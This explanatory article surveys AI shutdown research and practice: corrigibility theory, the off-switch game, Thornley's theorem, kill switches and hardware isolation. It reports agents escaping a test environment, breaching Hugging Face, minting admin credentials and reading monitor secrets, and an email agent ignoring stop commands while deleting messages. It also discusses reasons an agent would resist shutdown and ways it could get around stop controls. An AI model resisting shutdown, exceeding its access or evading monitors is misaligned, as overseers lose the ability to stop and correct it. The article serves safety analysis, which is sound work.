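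An agent might also interfere specifically to avoid being shut down. Only this case needs a motive to survive, and the motive doesn't have to be an instinct. Almost any unfinished task gives an agent a reason to keep running because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Words such as "want" and "prefer" are shorthand in this literature. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) tells readers who object to them to imagine an agent that acts as if it wanted something.

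In each case the operator sees that the request has gone out and the agent is still running, but the remedies differ. Giving the stop service its own machine prevents the overload, and a clear instruction to leave the scheduled program alone may prevent the by-product. Neither remedy is dependable against an agent with a motive to interfere. Perez argues that agents in realistic settings usually fail through drift, taking one small, sensible-looking step after another until they cross a line. The formal research, however, is almost entirely about motive.

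### Making an agent indifferent to its button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They set four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
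- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

An agent could obey every stop command and still fail most of this list.

An early proposal was to compensate the agent for stopping. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent and stopping early is worth nothing. If the designer adds a reward of 10 for stopping, the agent gets 10 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking the stop button or by keeping it working. If the button's wire breaks, the agent has no reason to spend even a little effort repairing it. It also has no reason to avoid creating helper programs that ignore the button.

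Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a later version that deals with the helpers. The agent plans both for receiving the stop command and for not receiving it, while disregarding its own influence over which happens. It therefore prepares to obey, though it still has no incentive to keep people properly informed. *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the corrigibility work, said that no proposal had met all the conditions and called the problem "wide-open". Nine years later, Carey and Everitt still knew of no method that worked across plausible toy examples.

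Agents that learn by trial and error raise a different problem, because they also learn from being interrupted. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for every box it delivers, and staff stop it whenever it gets too close to the loading dock. It may learn that trips to the dock earn fewer points, although the staff only wanted to prevent a collision. If it can disable its stop button, it may learn that doing so earns more points. According to Perez's summary, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) found that such an agent can learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

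"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) treats an interruption as a temporary, forced change in the agent's behavior, to keep it from distorting what the agent learns. Off-policy learning methods estimate how much reward the best behavior would earn, whatever the agent actually did. With limits on how often interruptions occur, these methods can learn the same behavior as they would without interruptions. This doesn't help if the best behavior for earning the reward includes disabling the stop button.

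### When it pays to let a person decide

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an agent with a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan whose value to the person is U. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

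Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20, while the person knows the true value.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person allows the good plan and blocks the bad one. In general, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of the plan's possible values with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, so a robot facing a perfectly rational person never gains by disabling the switch. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, it does better by keeping the switch.

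The result depends on how uncertain the robot is and how well the person judges. Suppose the person judges correctly only nine times in ten. With the odds in the table, waiting is still worth 4.6 and remains the best choice. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, acting without asking is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 8.45, so the robot does slightly better by bypassing the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who use a more detailed model of human error, give the example of a car that is driving a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

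Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless at choosing plans. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the person's decision. If the robot could find out another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

An AI system may also judge people to be less reliable than they are. Developers often train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a rational person who has to choose anyway may choose differently on different days. The system treats this inconsistency as error, and if it is certain of its own estimate, it will stop deferring to people.

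Deferring to a person can be the wrong choice even when the person is fully rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an agent is helping someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the deletion code was written for. If the agent always asks before running the code, her best policy is to agree on the new version and refuse on the old one, where code written for the new version would crash the computer. But on the old version she then also refuses code that was written for it and would have worked. The two of them can do better if the agent sometimes doesn't ask.

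### When it pays to prevent the press

Thornley asks what an agent would do if it could influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one.

If an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0, and the chance that someone presses the stop button is 0.3, leaving the button alone gives it an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Reducing the chance of a press to 0.1 would raise that to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gain of 2 equals the reduction in the chance of a press multiplied by the value the agent would lose if the button were pressed. The agent would benefit overall as long as its loss from interfering was less than 2. If it valued shutdown more than finishing, it would gain by causing a press instead.

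Thornley proves that this holds for any agent that meets six conditions. Four are ordinary rules of consistent choice. For example, the agent prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and its preference between two options doesn't change when a third becomes available. The fifth is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. The sixth is that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

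The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between running and stopping, but Thornley argues that such indifference is hard to combine with usefulness. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer, so if it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. It can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, and in the others it prefers one run to the other, so it matters to the agent how long it runs.

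The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown. If it would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown tonight. Thornley examines whether developers could train a useful agent to violate any of the conditions, and finds none that they clearly could while keeping the agent easy to shut down.

### Obedience is not enough

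An obedient agent can still escape control if nobody realizes that it needs to be stopped. Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could ignore a request to end the conversation by opening a new window. It could also steer the conversation so that the request never comes. They define three conditions for an agent that people can reliably shut down:

- **Obedience:** the agent, along with any agents it has created, shuts down whenever the person requests it.
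- **Vigilance:** the agent leaves the person well enough informed to request a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** stopping the agent at that point would do no net harm.

The caution condition is needed because an agent might obey and conceal nothing, yet have made itself so essential to a city's electricity supply that nobody would dare to stop it. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions does no harm on average, judged by the person's own values.

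An agent could also ignore instructions and decide for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt show that such an agent may serve people well until they change their minds or simply want it to obey. Their three conditions protect people better, but developers can't easily check them, because two of them, vigilance and caution, depend on what the person truly values. If designers could specify those values exactly, they would have much less need for an off switch.

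The engineering in earlier sections is mostly about stopping a system reliably and safely. A management controller can make sure that a server stops, and a safe-state plan can limit the damage, but neither helps an operator recognize when to act.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these results don't support the common conclusion that it would be difficult to build competent agents that shut down on request when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

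Thorstad objects to the coffee argument because an agent may have many goals. Staying on helps it fetch the coffee, but it may also value doing what people ask, and the argument doesn't establish which goal the agent would put first. A catastrophe would also ruin many goals, and an agent that cared at all about human welfare would have a powerful reason to stop before causing one. Concluding that it would resist requires assuming that it gives human welfare little or no weight.

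The objection to Thornley's theorem is that it describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop, and a request can change what the agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting that it has found on a walk, but it drops the thing when told to because it also prefers obeying a command to disobeying it. Similarly, an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, so an agent that cares about results should now expect worse results from continuing. The theorem also requires the agent to be indifferent to tampering with the button, and an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent to that after a request. Thornley is right that developers can't yet build agents that always do what we want. But Thorstad points out that a dog that sometimes disobeys still won't eat its owner, which suggests that an imperfectly obedient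 agent won't necessarily do something extreme.

Defenders of the theorem can reply that a request changes an agent's mind only under some conditions. In the off-switch game, a robot that is confident in its plan and doubts the person's judgment does better by going ahead. Thornley also doubts that training can produce a dependable aversion to tampering. An agent rewarded for not blocking the button might learn only not to block it. It could still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or make copies that don't respond to it. Or the aversion might be broad enough but too weak to outweigh an unusually valuable opportunity. Thorstad answers that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore a warning, which is the point in dispute.

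Other arguments that an agent would resist shutdown rely on counting the goals it could have. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) consider an agent in a situation that its training never covered. They take any assignment of rewards to states that makes shutting down the best choice, and swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. After the swap, shutting down is no longer best if the agent cares enough about the future. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of possible reward assignments that favor shutdown, so the agent will probably resist if training makes all the assignments equally likely.

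Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned about theft in general. Current AI models also apply lessons to new cases, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is little evidence of how that agent will behave. These criticisms of the counting seem right to me, but they leave open whether training has taught a particular agent to respect stop commands. Thorstad agrees that agents would be safer if they encountered more shutdown requests during training.

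According to Thorstad's review, some current models interfered with an announced shutdown in tests, and clearer instructions reduced or removed this behavior. Thorstad doesn't expect critics to deny that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations. The dispute is about whether they would resist when doing so would result in a catastrophe.

Thorstad also warns that guarding against resistance can make agents worse at their work. Cullen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Thornley, train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Suppose such an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or ten by pressing a button that extends the run. It chooses at random and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects ten. The researchers know about this loss, but whether the safeguard justifies it depends on how likely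 resistance is, which nobody can yet measure well.

### Putting the stop command first

Benavoli and colleagues show why a large bonus for obeying a stop command isn't enough to ensure that an agent obeys. Suppose that obeying earns 100 points and that each completed task earns 10. An agent with eleven tasks left would get 110 points by ignoring the command. Raising the bonus only raises the number of tasks the agent must have left before disobeying earns more points. An infinite bonus fails because infinity plus 3 is no smaller than infinity plus 7, so the agent can no longer tell good work from bad.

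One proposed solution is to give each option two scores. The first records whether the agent is following the stop instruction. The second records how well it does its task, and counts only when options tie on the first. After a stop command, stopping with poor work (1, 3) ranks above continuing with superb work (0, 1,000,000). If there has been no command, continuing gets the 1, so the agent doesn't shut itself down unprompted, and the task score decides among the ways of continuing.

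Absolute priorities often go wrong under uncertainty. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive at all. Benavoli and colleagues think "shut down when told" is clear enough to avoid most of this trouble, provided the surrounding equipment can bring everything to a safe state, as a qualified pilot can when the autopilot goes off. They also recommend building the priority in, because an agent that learned it from examples might learn to favor whichever was more common in the data, stopping or running.

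However, their model ranks obeying a shutdown command above everything else only once the command exists. This doesn't by itself stop an agent from persuading the operator not to give one. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition addresses that problem.

### An agent that tries to switch itself off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a system whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal, if it can't achieve that, is to do useful work. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what it can reach, and its off switch is between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, and the inner one just strong enough that an escape would worry them.

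Suppose an AI system's goal is to be shut down. If it is too weak to reach its off switch, it keeps working. If it is capable enough to break out of the inner sandbox, it reaches the switch and turns off. For example, designers who worry about a system gaining open access to the internet could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had proposed a similar design in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024). They discuss an objection from Soares and colleagues that such a system would have an incentive to manipulate people into turning it off, perhaps by alarming them. Goldstein and Robinson consider the problem less serious than it looks.

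Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous system, but it rests on four strong assumptions:

- The designers have foreseen every dangerous ability, and a weaker form of each is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Abilities grow gradually enough that developers test a system at that weaker level before they build a dangerous one.
- That system does escape and press the switch immediately.
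- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer doubts several of these. After a shutdown, developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until the system was dangerous and still couldn't reach its switch. The system might find a destructive way to make sure it was off. People could also come to depend on a system that worked well for years, then lose it when it finally got out of the sandbox. Conitzer therefore offers the idea as an addition to other safety measures. The idea relies on the agent's own efforts to stop it, so it also fails if training produces a goal other than the intended one.

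### The argument for an out-of-band stop

All these proposals try to make an agent cooperate with its own shutdown. The case for a stop that doesn't need cooperation is simpler, and it doesn't depend on settling what agents will want:

1. A stop that needs a component's cooperation fails when that component fails.
2. AI agents can sometimes change the components that their stops depend on.
3. Some failures to stop an agent are costly enough to matter.

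Operators of such agents should therefore have at least one stop path that runs outside everything the agent can change.

In-band stops usually work, but their routine success is a poor guide to emergencies, because the fault that makes a stop necessary may also disable it. Cloud customers routinely shut down virtual machines through the guest operating system, for example, but when that system hangs, they rely on a forced stop from outside it.

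Operators should withhold the permissions an agent would need to change these components. If they succeed, the stop path is out-of-band for that agent. But it is hard to be sure they have found every route. OpenAI, for example, meant to isolate the agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Thorstad argues that an agent able to interfere may have no reason to. Such an agent could still interfere by accident or as a by-product of other actions, and nobody can yet measure an agent's motives well enough to rely on their absence.

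Thorstad's doubts about catastrophe bear most directly on how much harm a failure would do, but the case for an independent stop doesn't depend on catastrophe. Suppose a company expects its agent to do something seriously harmful once in ten years, its ordinary stop command to fail on one such occasion in twenty, and each failure to cost $10 million. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $50,000 a year. An independent stop is worth having if it prevents most of that loss and costs less than it saves, including the cost of false alarms. It also needn't make the agent worse at its job, unlike training the agent not to care how long it runs. For an agent that only drafts letters for someone to check, the expected loss might be a few dollars a year, and an ordinary stop command would be enough.

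## How running AI agents are stopped in practice

An AI agent's program runs in a loop: it sends the model a record of the task so far, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and adds the result to the record. An operator can try to stop the agent by adding a request to stop to the record, by breaking the loop, or by removing something the loop needs, such as the computer, the credentials or the model. The request works only if the agent cooperates. Breaking the loop depends less on its cooperation, and removing something the loop needs depends on it least.

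### Telling an agent to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. It ran on OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents on a personal computer, in this case a Mac mini. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked. On her real inbox, it lost her instruction to ask before acting and began deleting messages. She typed commands on her phone telling it to stop, but it kept going, so she had to run to the Mac mini to halt it.

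Yue blamed compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a task's record with a summary when the record grows too long for the model to process at once. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of reported AI harms, repeats her explanation that the instruction was lost this way. That would explain why the agent stopped asking for permission, but not why it ignored new messages telling it to stop. Some agent programs hold new messages until the current series of actions is over, which may have happened here.

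Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. All the reports rely on Yue's posts, which included screenshots of the ignored commands, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. The reports agree that her messages did not stop the agent and that she ended it from the computer it was running on.

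An agent can also be too willing to stop. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop message therefore needs some proof of who sent it, as well as a model that will act on it.

Someone trying to stop another person's agent may be able to use only text. For example, a website owner can't access the computer running an agent that is collecting personal data from the site, but can put text on a page that the agent will read. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested this method in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful prompts covering eight kinds of misuse, and placed text meant to stop the agent on the second page it visited. They also tested the same texts on agents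 doing 250 harmless tasks.

The texts stopped some harmful agents, but not reliably, and the results depended heavily on the model. Every text also stopped harmless agents. These results are a best case, because every agent in the test was shown the text, whereas a real agent might never open the page.

### Stops that don't need the model's agreement

Many agent programs have a stop button or a key that interrupts the loop. The program handles the press directly and doesn't start the next action, regardless of what the model would have replied. This works only if the program is still responding and the operator can reach its controls. Yue evidently couldn't reach them from her phone. An agent that can edit its own program's files could also disable the button.

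The next option is to kill the agent's process or, if the agent has administrative rights over the operating system, to stop the whole virtual machine from outside. Stopping the machine also ends any programs the agent started there.

Revoking credentials leaves the agent running but makes other services refuse its requests. Axios describes a commercial product that does this, Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The vendor says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only of credentials the product controls, so a password the agent found elsewhere might still work.

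Finally, the company that runs the model can stop answering the agent's requests. The agent's program may keep running, but it receives no more decisions to carry out unless it can switch to another model. Withdrawing a model altogether affects far more people. In June 2026, according to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until July 1.

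### What carries on after a stop

Suppose a company's agent, running on a rented virtual machine, has asked an online storage service to delete 10,000 old files, which will take an hour. It has also started a script on its own machine, launched a second agent on another machine, and created a spare access key. The table shows what typically happens to each of these when the operator stops the first agent.

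| Stop | Queued deletions | Script on the same machine | Second agent | Spare key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message that the model heeds | Continue unless the agent cancels them | Continues unless the agent ends it | Continues unless the agent ends it | Works unless the agent deletes it |
| Interrupting the agent's program | Continue | May continue | Continues | Still works |
| Killing the process | Continue | May continue | Continues | Still works |
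| Stopping the virtual machine | Continue | Ends | Continues | Still works |
| Revoking the agent's original key | Usually continue | Continues, but can't use that key | Continues, but can't use that key | Still works |
| Cutting off the agent's model account | Continue | Continues | Stalls if it shares the account | Still works |

None of the forced stops cancels the deletions, because the storage service has already accepted the request and can carry it out without the agent. The operator has to cancel them at the storage service. An orchestrator may also start a replacement after the process or the virtual machine stops.

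A shutdown request is the least dependable way to stop an agent, but it is the only one that lets the agent clean up. The agent could cancel scheduled deletions, end a script or a second agent, and delete a spare key. It knows about these things, and the operator may not. As with other software, asking first makes sense unless the agent is doing serious harm. If it is, the operator should revoke its credentials and stop its machine immediately, then use the logs to find whatever it left running.

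The people who can carry out these steps often work for different organizations. Feldgoise and colleagues divide AI kill switches into "intervention levels", from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Each level has an owner who has the technical control to carry out a stop and may not be the AI system's developer. In the example, the company can kill the process, but the cloud provider controls the machine it runs on, and the model's developer controls the model service.

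A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive action that will end the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions, which the owners of different levels would have to coordinate. Choosing the right action also requires knowing where the incident is coming from.

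### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing who was behind it, according to Perez. The intruders were AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Hugging Face could remove them from its own systems and replace stolen credentials, but it couldn't stop the agents themselves, which were still running on OpenAI's computers when it disclosed the intrusion on July 16.

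OpenAI had already missed several chances to stop them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report give the following dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test but advise that it needn't stop. |
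| July 5 | After an outage, staff take the affected service offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access. |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. |
| July 20 | OpenAI blocks the test from running at all. |
| July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family. |
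| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, which staff had since found running. |

OpenAI first stopped the runs on July 19, 11 days after the agents regained internet access and 22 days after the June alert. The alert had worked, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that staff had traced the activity to agents moving through the network before they decided to let the test continue. A better shutdown mechanism would have made no difference before July 19, because nobody tried to stop the runs.

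Stopping the runs also didn't undo what the agents had set up. Early on July 20, OpenAI terminated six pods that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. The agents had also obtained access tokens valid for a year. On July 19, agents running on a different model had found signing keys that the earlier agents left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. Stopping only the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

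In the final entry in the table, the confirmation was wrong. For six days, OpenAI had a report that the whole family of models was shut down, but one little-used version was still running.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed what staff must do after an alert. Automated monitors now read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff could leave the test running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it if the alert had been rated that severe, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

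An agent can do a lot in 30 minutes. On July 11, agents uploaded a rigged file to Hugging Face and were sharing production credentials from its servers 29 minutes later. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the notification to reach staff, so an hour could pass between a monitor's detection and a pause. OpenAI is therefore building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page. It is also working on a way to halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. It eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

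Automatic shutdown suits internal tests because a false alarm usually wastes only some time and computing power, and researchers can run the test again. It is harder to justify for an agent in the middle of moving a customer's database.

A shutdown triggered by a monitor also works only if the monitor notices the problem. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after studying the incident. Monitors may do worse against behavior that nobody has studied. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

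The monitors also need protection from the agents they watch. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Reading those credentials could be a step toward switching the sensors off.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database to examine how often anything stops an AI system that is causing harm. Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently sort the other 1,400 into fixed categories. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed before the final analysis, and personally decided those that involved AI agents or physical harm. Perez also removed incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

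In 972 of the cases Perez classified, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Withdrawing a system after the harm was over didn't count as stopping it. For example, a security robot at a shopping mall hit a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. Perez counts this as a case where nothing stopped the system, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

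The other 241 incidents ended in one of five ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

Built-in technical stops, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the least common way the publicly reported harms in the table ended. This doesn't show that they usually fail, because a cutoff that works quickly may prevent the harm, and then there may be no incident to report.

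Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it, as at OpenAI in June. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

For systems that acted with little supervision, the balance was reversed, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents, so they provide little evidence about whether companies can stop the kind of agent that deleted Yue's email. Her case isn't in the data because the database added it in June, and the OpenAI incident came later still.

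Using language models as coders adds some uncertainty. Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. They could also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed and changed the answer in five. These cases were chosen for being difficult or serious, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower.

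The division between legal and technical gaps is less certain than the count of stops. Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on it, and one rule had a large influence. Under that rule, harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, counted as legal gaps because there was no duty to remove them. Someone who thought the main problem was the lack of a reliable way to screen such content would classify many of these cases as technical gaps.

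### Controls outside the agent's own process

The company or court behind most of these stops has to notice the harm before it can act. Another approach is to check each action before it takes effect, which also gives the operator a place to refuse everything at once. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, propose four properties for such a control:

1. It runs in a separate process, and the agent can't change its code, settings or stored data. If the check were part of the agent's own program, an agent able to run code there could replace it.
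2. Every consequential action has to pass through it, and there is no other route. Otherwise the agent could simply not ask for permission.
3. If it breaks down or gives an unreadable answer, the action doesn't happen. The agent can't start without it, and must halt consequential actions if it stays unreachable.
4. It records every action it allows in a log that outsiders can verify, using a signing key that the control doesn't hold. If an attacker took over the control and approved everything, the log would expose the false approvals.

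Dobrin and Chmiel think the main weakness of rival products concerns the second property, because in those products the agent's own program calls the control. The third property makes the system stop by default, but it also means that whenever the control fails, every agent that relies on it stops working.

Dobrin and Chmiel's employer, ARYA Labs, developed a control with these properties, and they tested it on a copy of the company's self-modifying AI system. They gave the system the goal of escaping and had it attempt 1,000 changes to its own software. The control allowed the 296 harmless changes and refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts. After they used the kill switch, which sets the system's permitted autonomy to zero, the control refused all of the next 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones.

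This is good evidence that the switch blocks every action sent to it for approval, but weaker evidence that an agent couldn't get around it. The developers chose the types of attack, and they checked the control's decisions without confirming that approved changes then took lasting effect. Blocking new actions also wouldn't cancel those already submitted, such as the 10,000 deletions queued at the storage service.

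The largest assumption is that the computer and network around the agent are secure and that the agent can't read the operator's signing key. OpenAI's agents gained full control of a machine that their test environment ran on. An agent with that much access could interfere with a separate process on the same machine, so the shutdown control would need to run on hardware that the agent can't reach.

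## Off-switches built into AI hardware

Some engineers want to build the stop control into the hardware, so that an agent can't disable it even after taking over the operating system. In one design, the model runs on processors that have no wires leading to the part that can halt them. In others, the chips stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run. All these designs are still proposals, although some of their parts are already on sale.

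### Separate processors for the model and its supervisor

On an ordinary server, a virtual machine and the host software that supervises it share processor cores, the units that execute instructions. The processor keeps them apart with permission checks, but both leave traces in shared parts such as the caches. A program can sometimes use these traces to work out what the host software is doing.

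In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a computer that runs an AI model and its supervising software, called a hypervisor, on separate processor cores. The hypervisor's cores have their own memory. The model's cores have no connection to that memory, so the separation doesn't depend on anyone setting permissions correctly.

Private control wires run from the hypervisor cores to the model cores. The hypervisor can use them to pause a model core, read and change its contents, or cut its power. It can also stop the model from adding new program code to its own memory, which is meant to prevent the model from rewriting itself.

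The model cores can't operate a disk, a network card or even a graphics processor directly. To use one, the model writes a request into a small area of memory it shares with the hypervisor, and then interrupts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor checks the request, operates the device and returns the result. A filter limits how often the model can interrupt, because too many requests could keep the hypervisor from doing anything else.

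The hypervisor still has to interpret data that the model writes to the shared memory, and a bug in the code that does this could let a malicious request take over the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues therefore want the hypervisor to be small and formally verified, meaning that its developers prove mathematically that it is free of certain kinds of error. If the hypervisor detects a fault in itself, it restarts with the model disconnected.

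The design would also make models more expensive to run, because every request to a graphics processor would go through the hypervisor, and these processors do most of a large model's computation. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge the extra cost but don't estimate it.

### Six levels, up to destruction

Guillotine has six levels of isolation.

| Level | What happens to the model | How to undo it |
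|---|---|---|
| Standard | It runs and communicates through the hypervisor | Nothing to undo |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts or records more of its communication | Change the settings |
| Severed | It can't communicate, but its cores stay on | Restore the connections |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the power and network cables | Reconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | As for offline, but the machinery damages the cables | Replace the cables |
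| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | Impossible |

The "severed" level preserves evidence that a power cut would erase, because investigators can examine the model's memory while the model is unable to act. It is also easy to undo, so staff could order it on weak evidence. Immolation is much harder to justify. If the model has already copied itself to another site, burning the building destroys the evidence and leaves the copy running.

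Seven administrators control the isolation level from a console with its own wires to the hypervisor cores. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. If a model tricked or persuaded four administrators into helping it, they couldn't relax the isolation, and the other three could still tighten it. If five helped, they could relax it, and the remaining two couldn't tighten it again.

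The drawback of this arrangement is that any three administrators can shut the model down by mistake. The published rule makes no exception for the levels that destroy equipment, so three people could also order a fire. Requiring five votes for the two destructive levels would be safer, since the offline level already cuts all power.

The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange heartbeat signals. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so cutting the wire to the console can't keep the model running.

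A software detector can also raise an alarm and tighten the isolation, but only the administrators can relax it. Mickens and colleagues do not specify the detector's design. Guillotine would therefore not have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff chose to leave the test running.

The paper, written for a workshop on operating systems, describes no prototype. It calls for laws that would require the riskiest models to run on such machines, and for inspectors to check that nobody has tampered with the hardware or added to it.

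### Chips that need a license

Guillotine works only if the computer's owners want to be able to stop the model. Chip licensing is mainly for cases where they don't, such as when someone has smuggled or stolen the chips. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location with no internet connection, so licensed chips stop by default.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington policy institute Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module for every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running if its firmware was out of date or it lacked a required operating license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a license as a temporary password for a set amount of computation. Once the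 chip has done that much computation, it shuts down or slows down.

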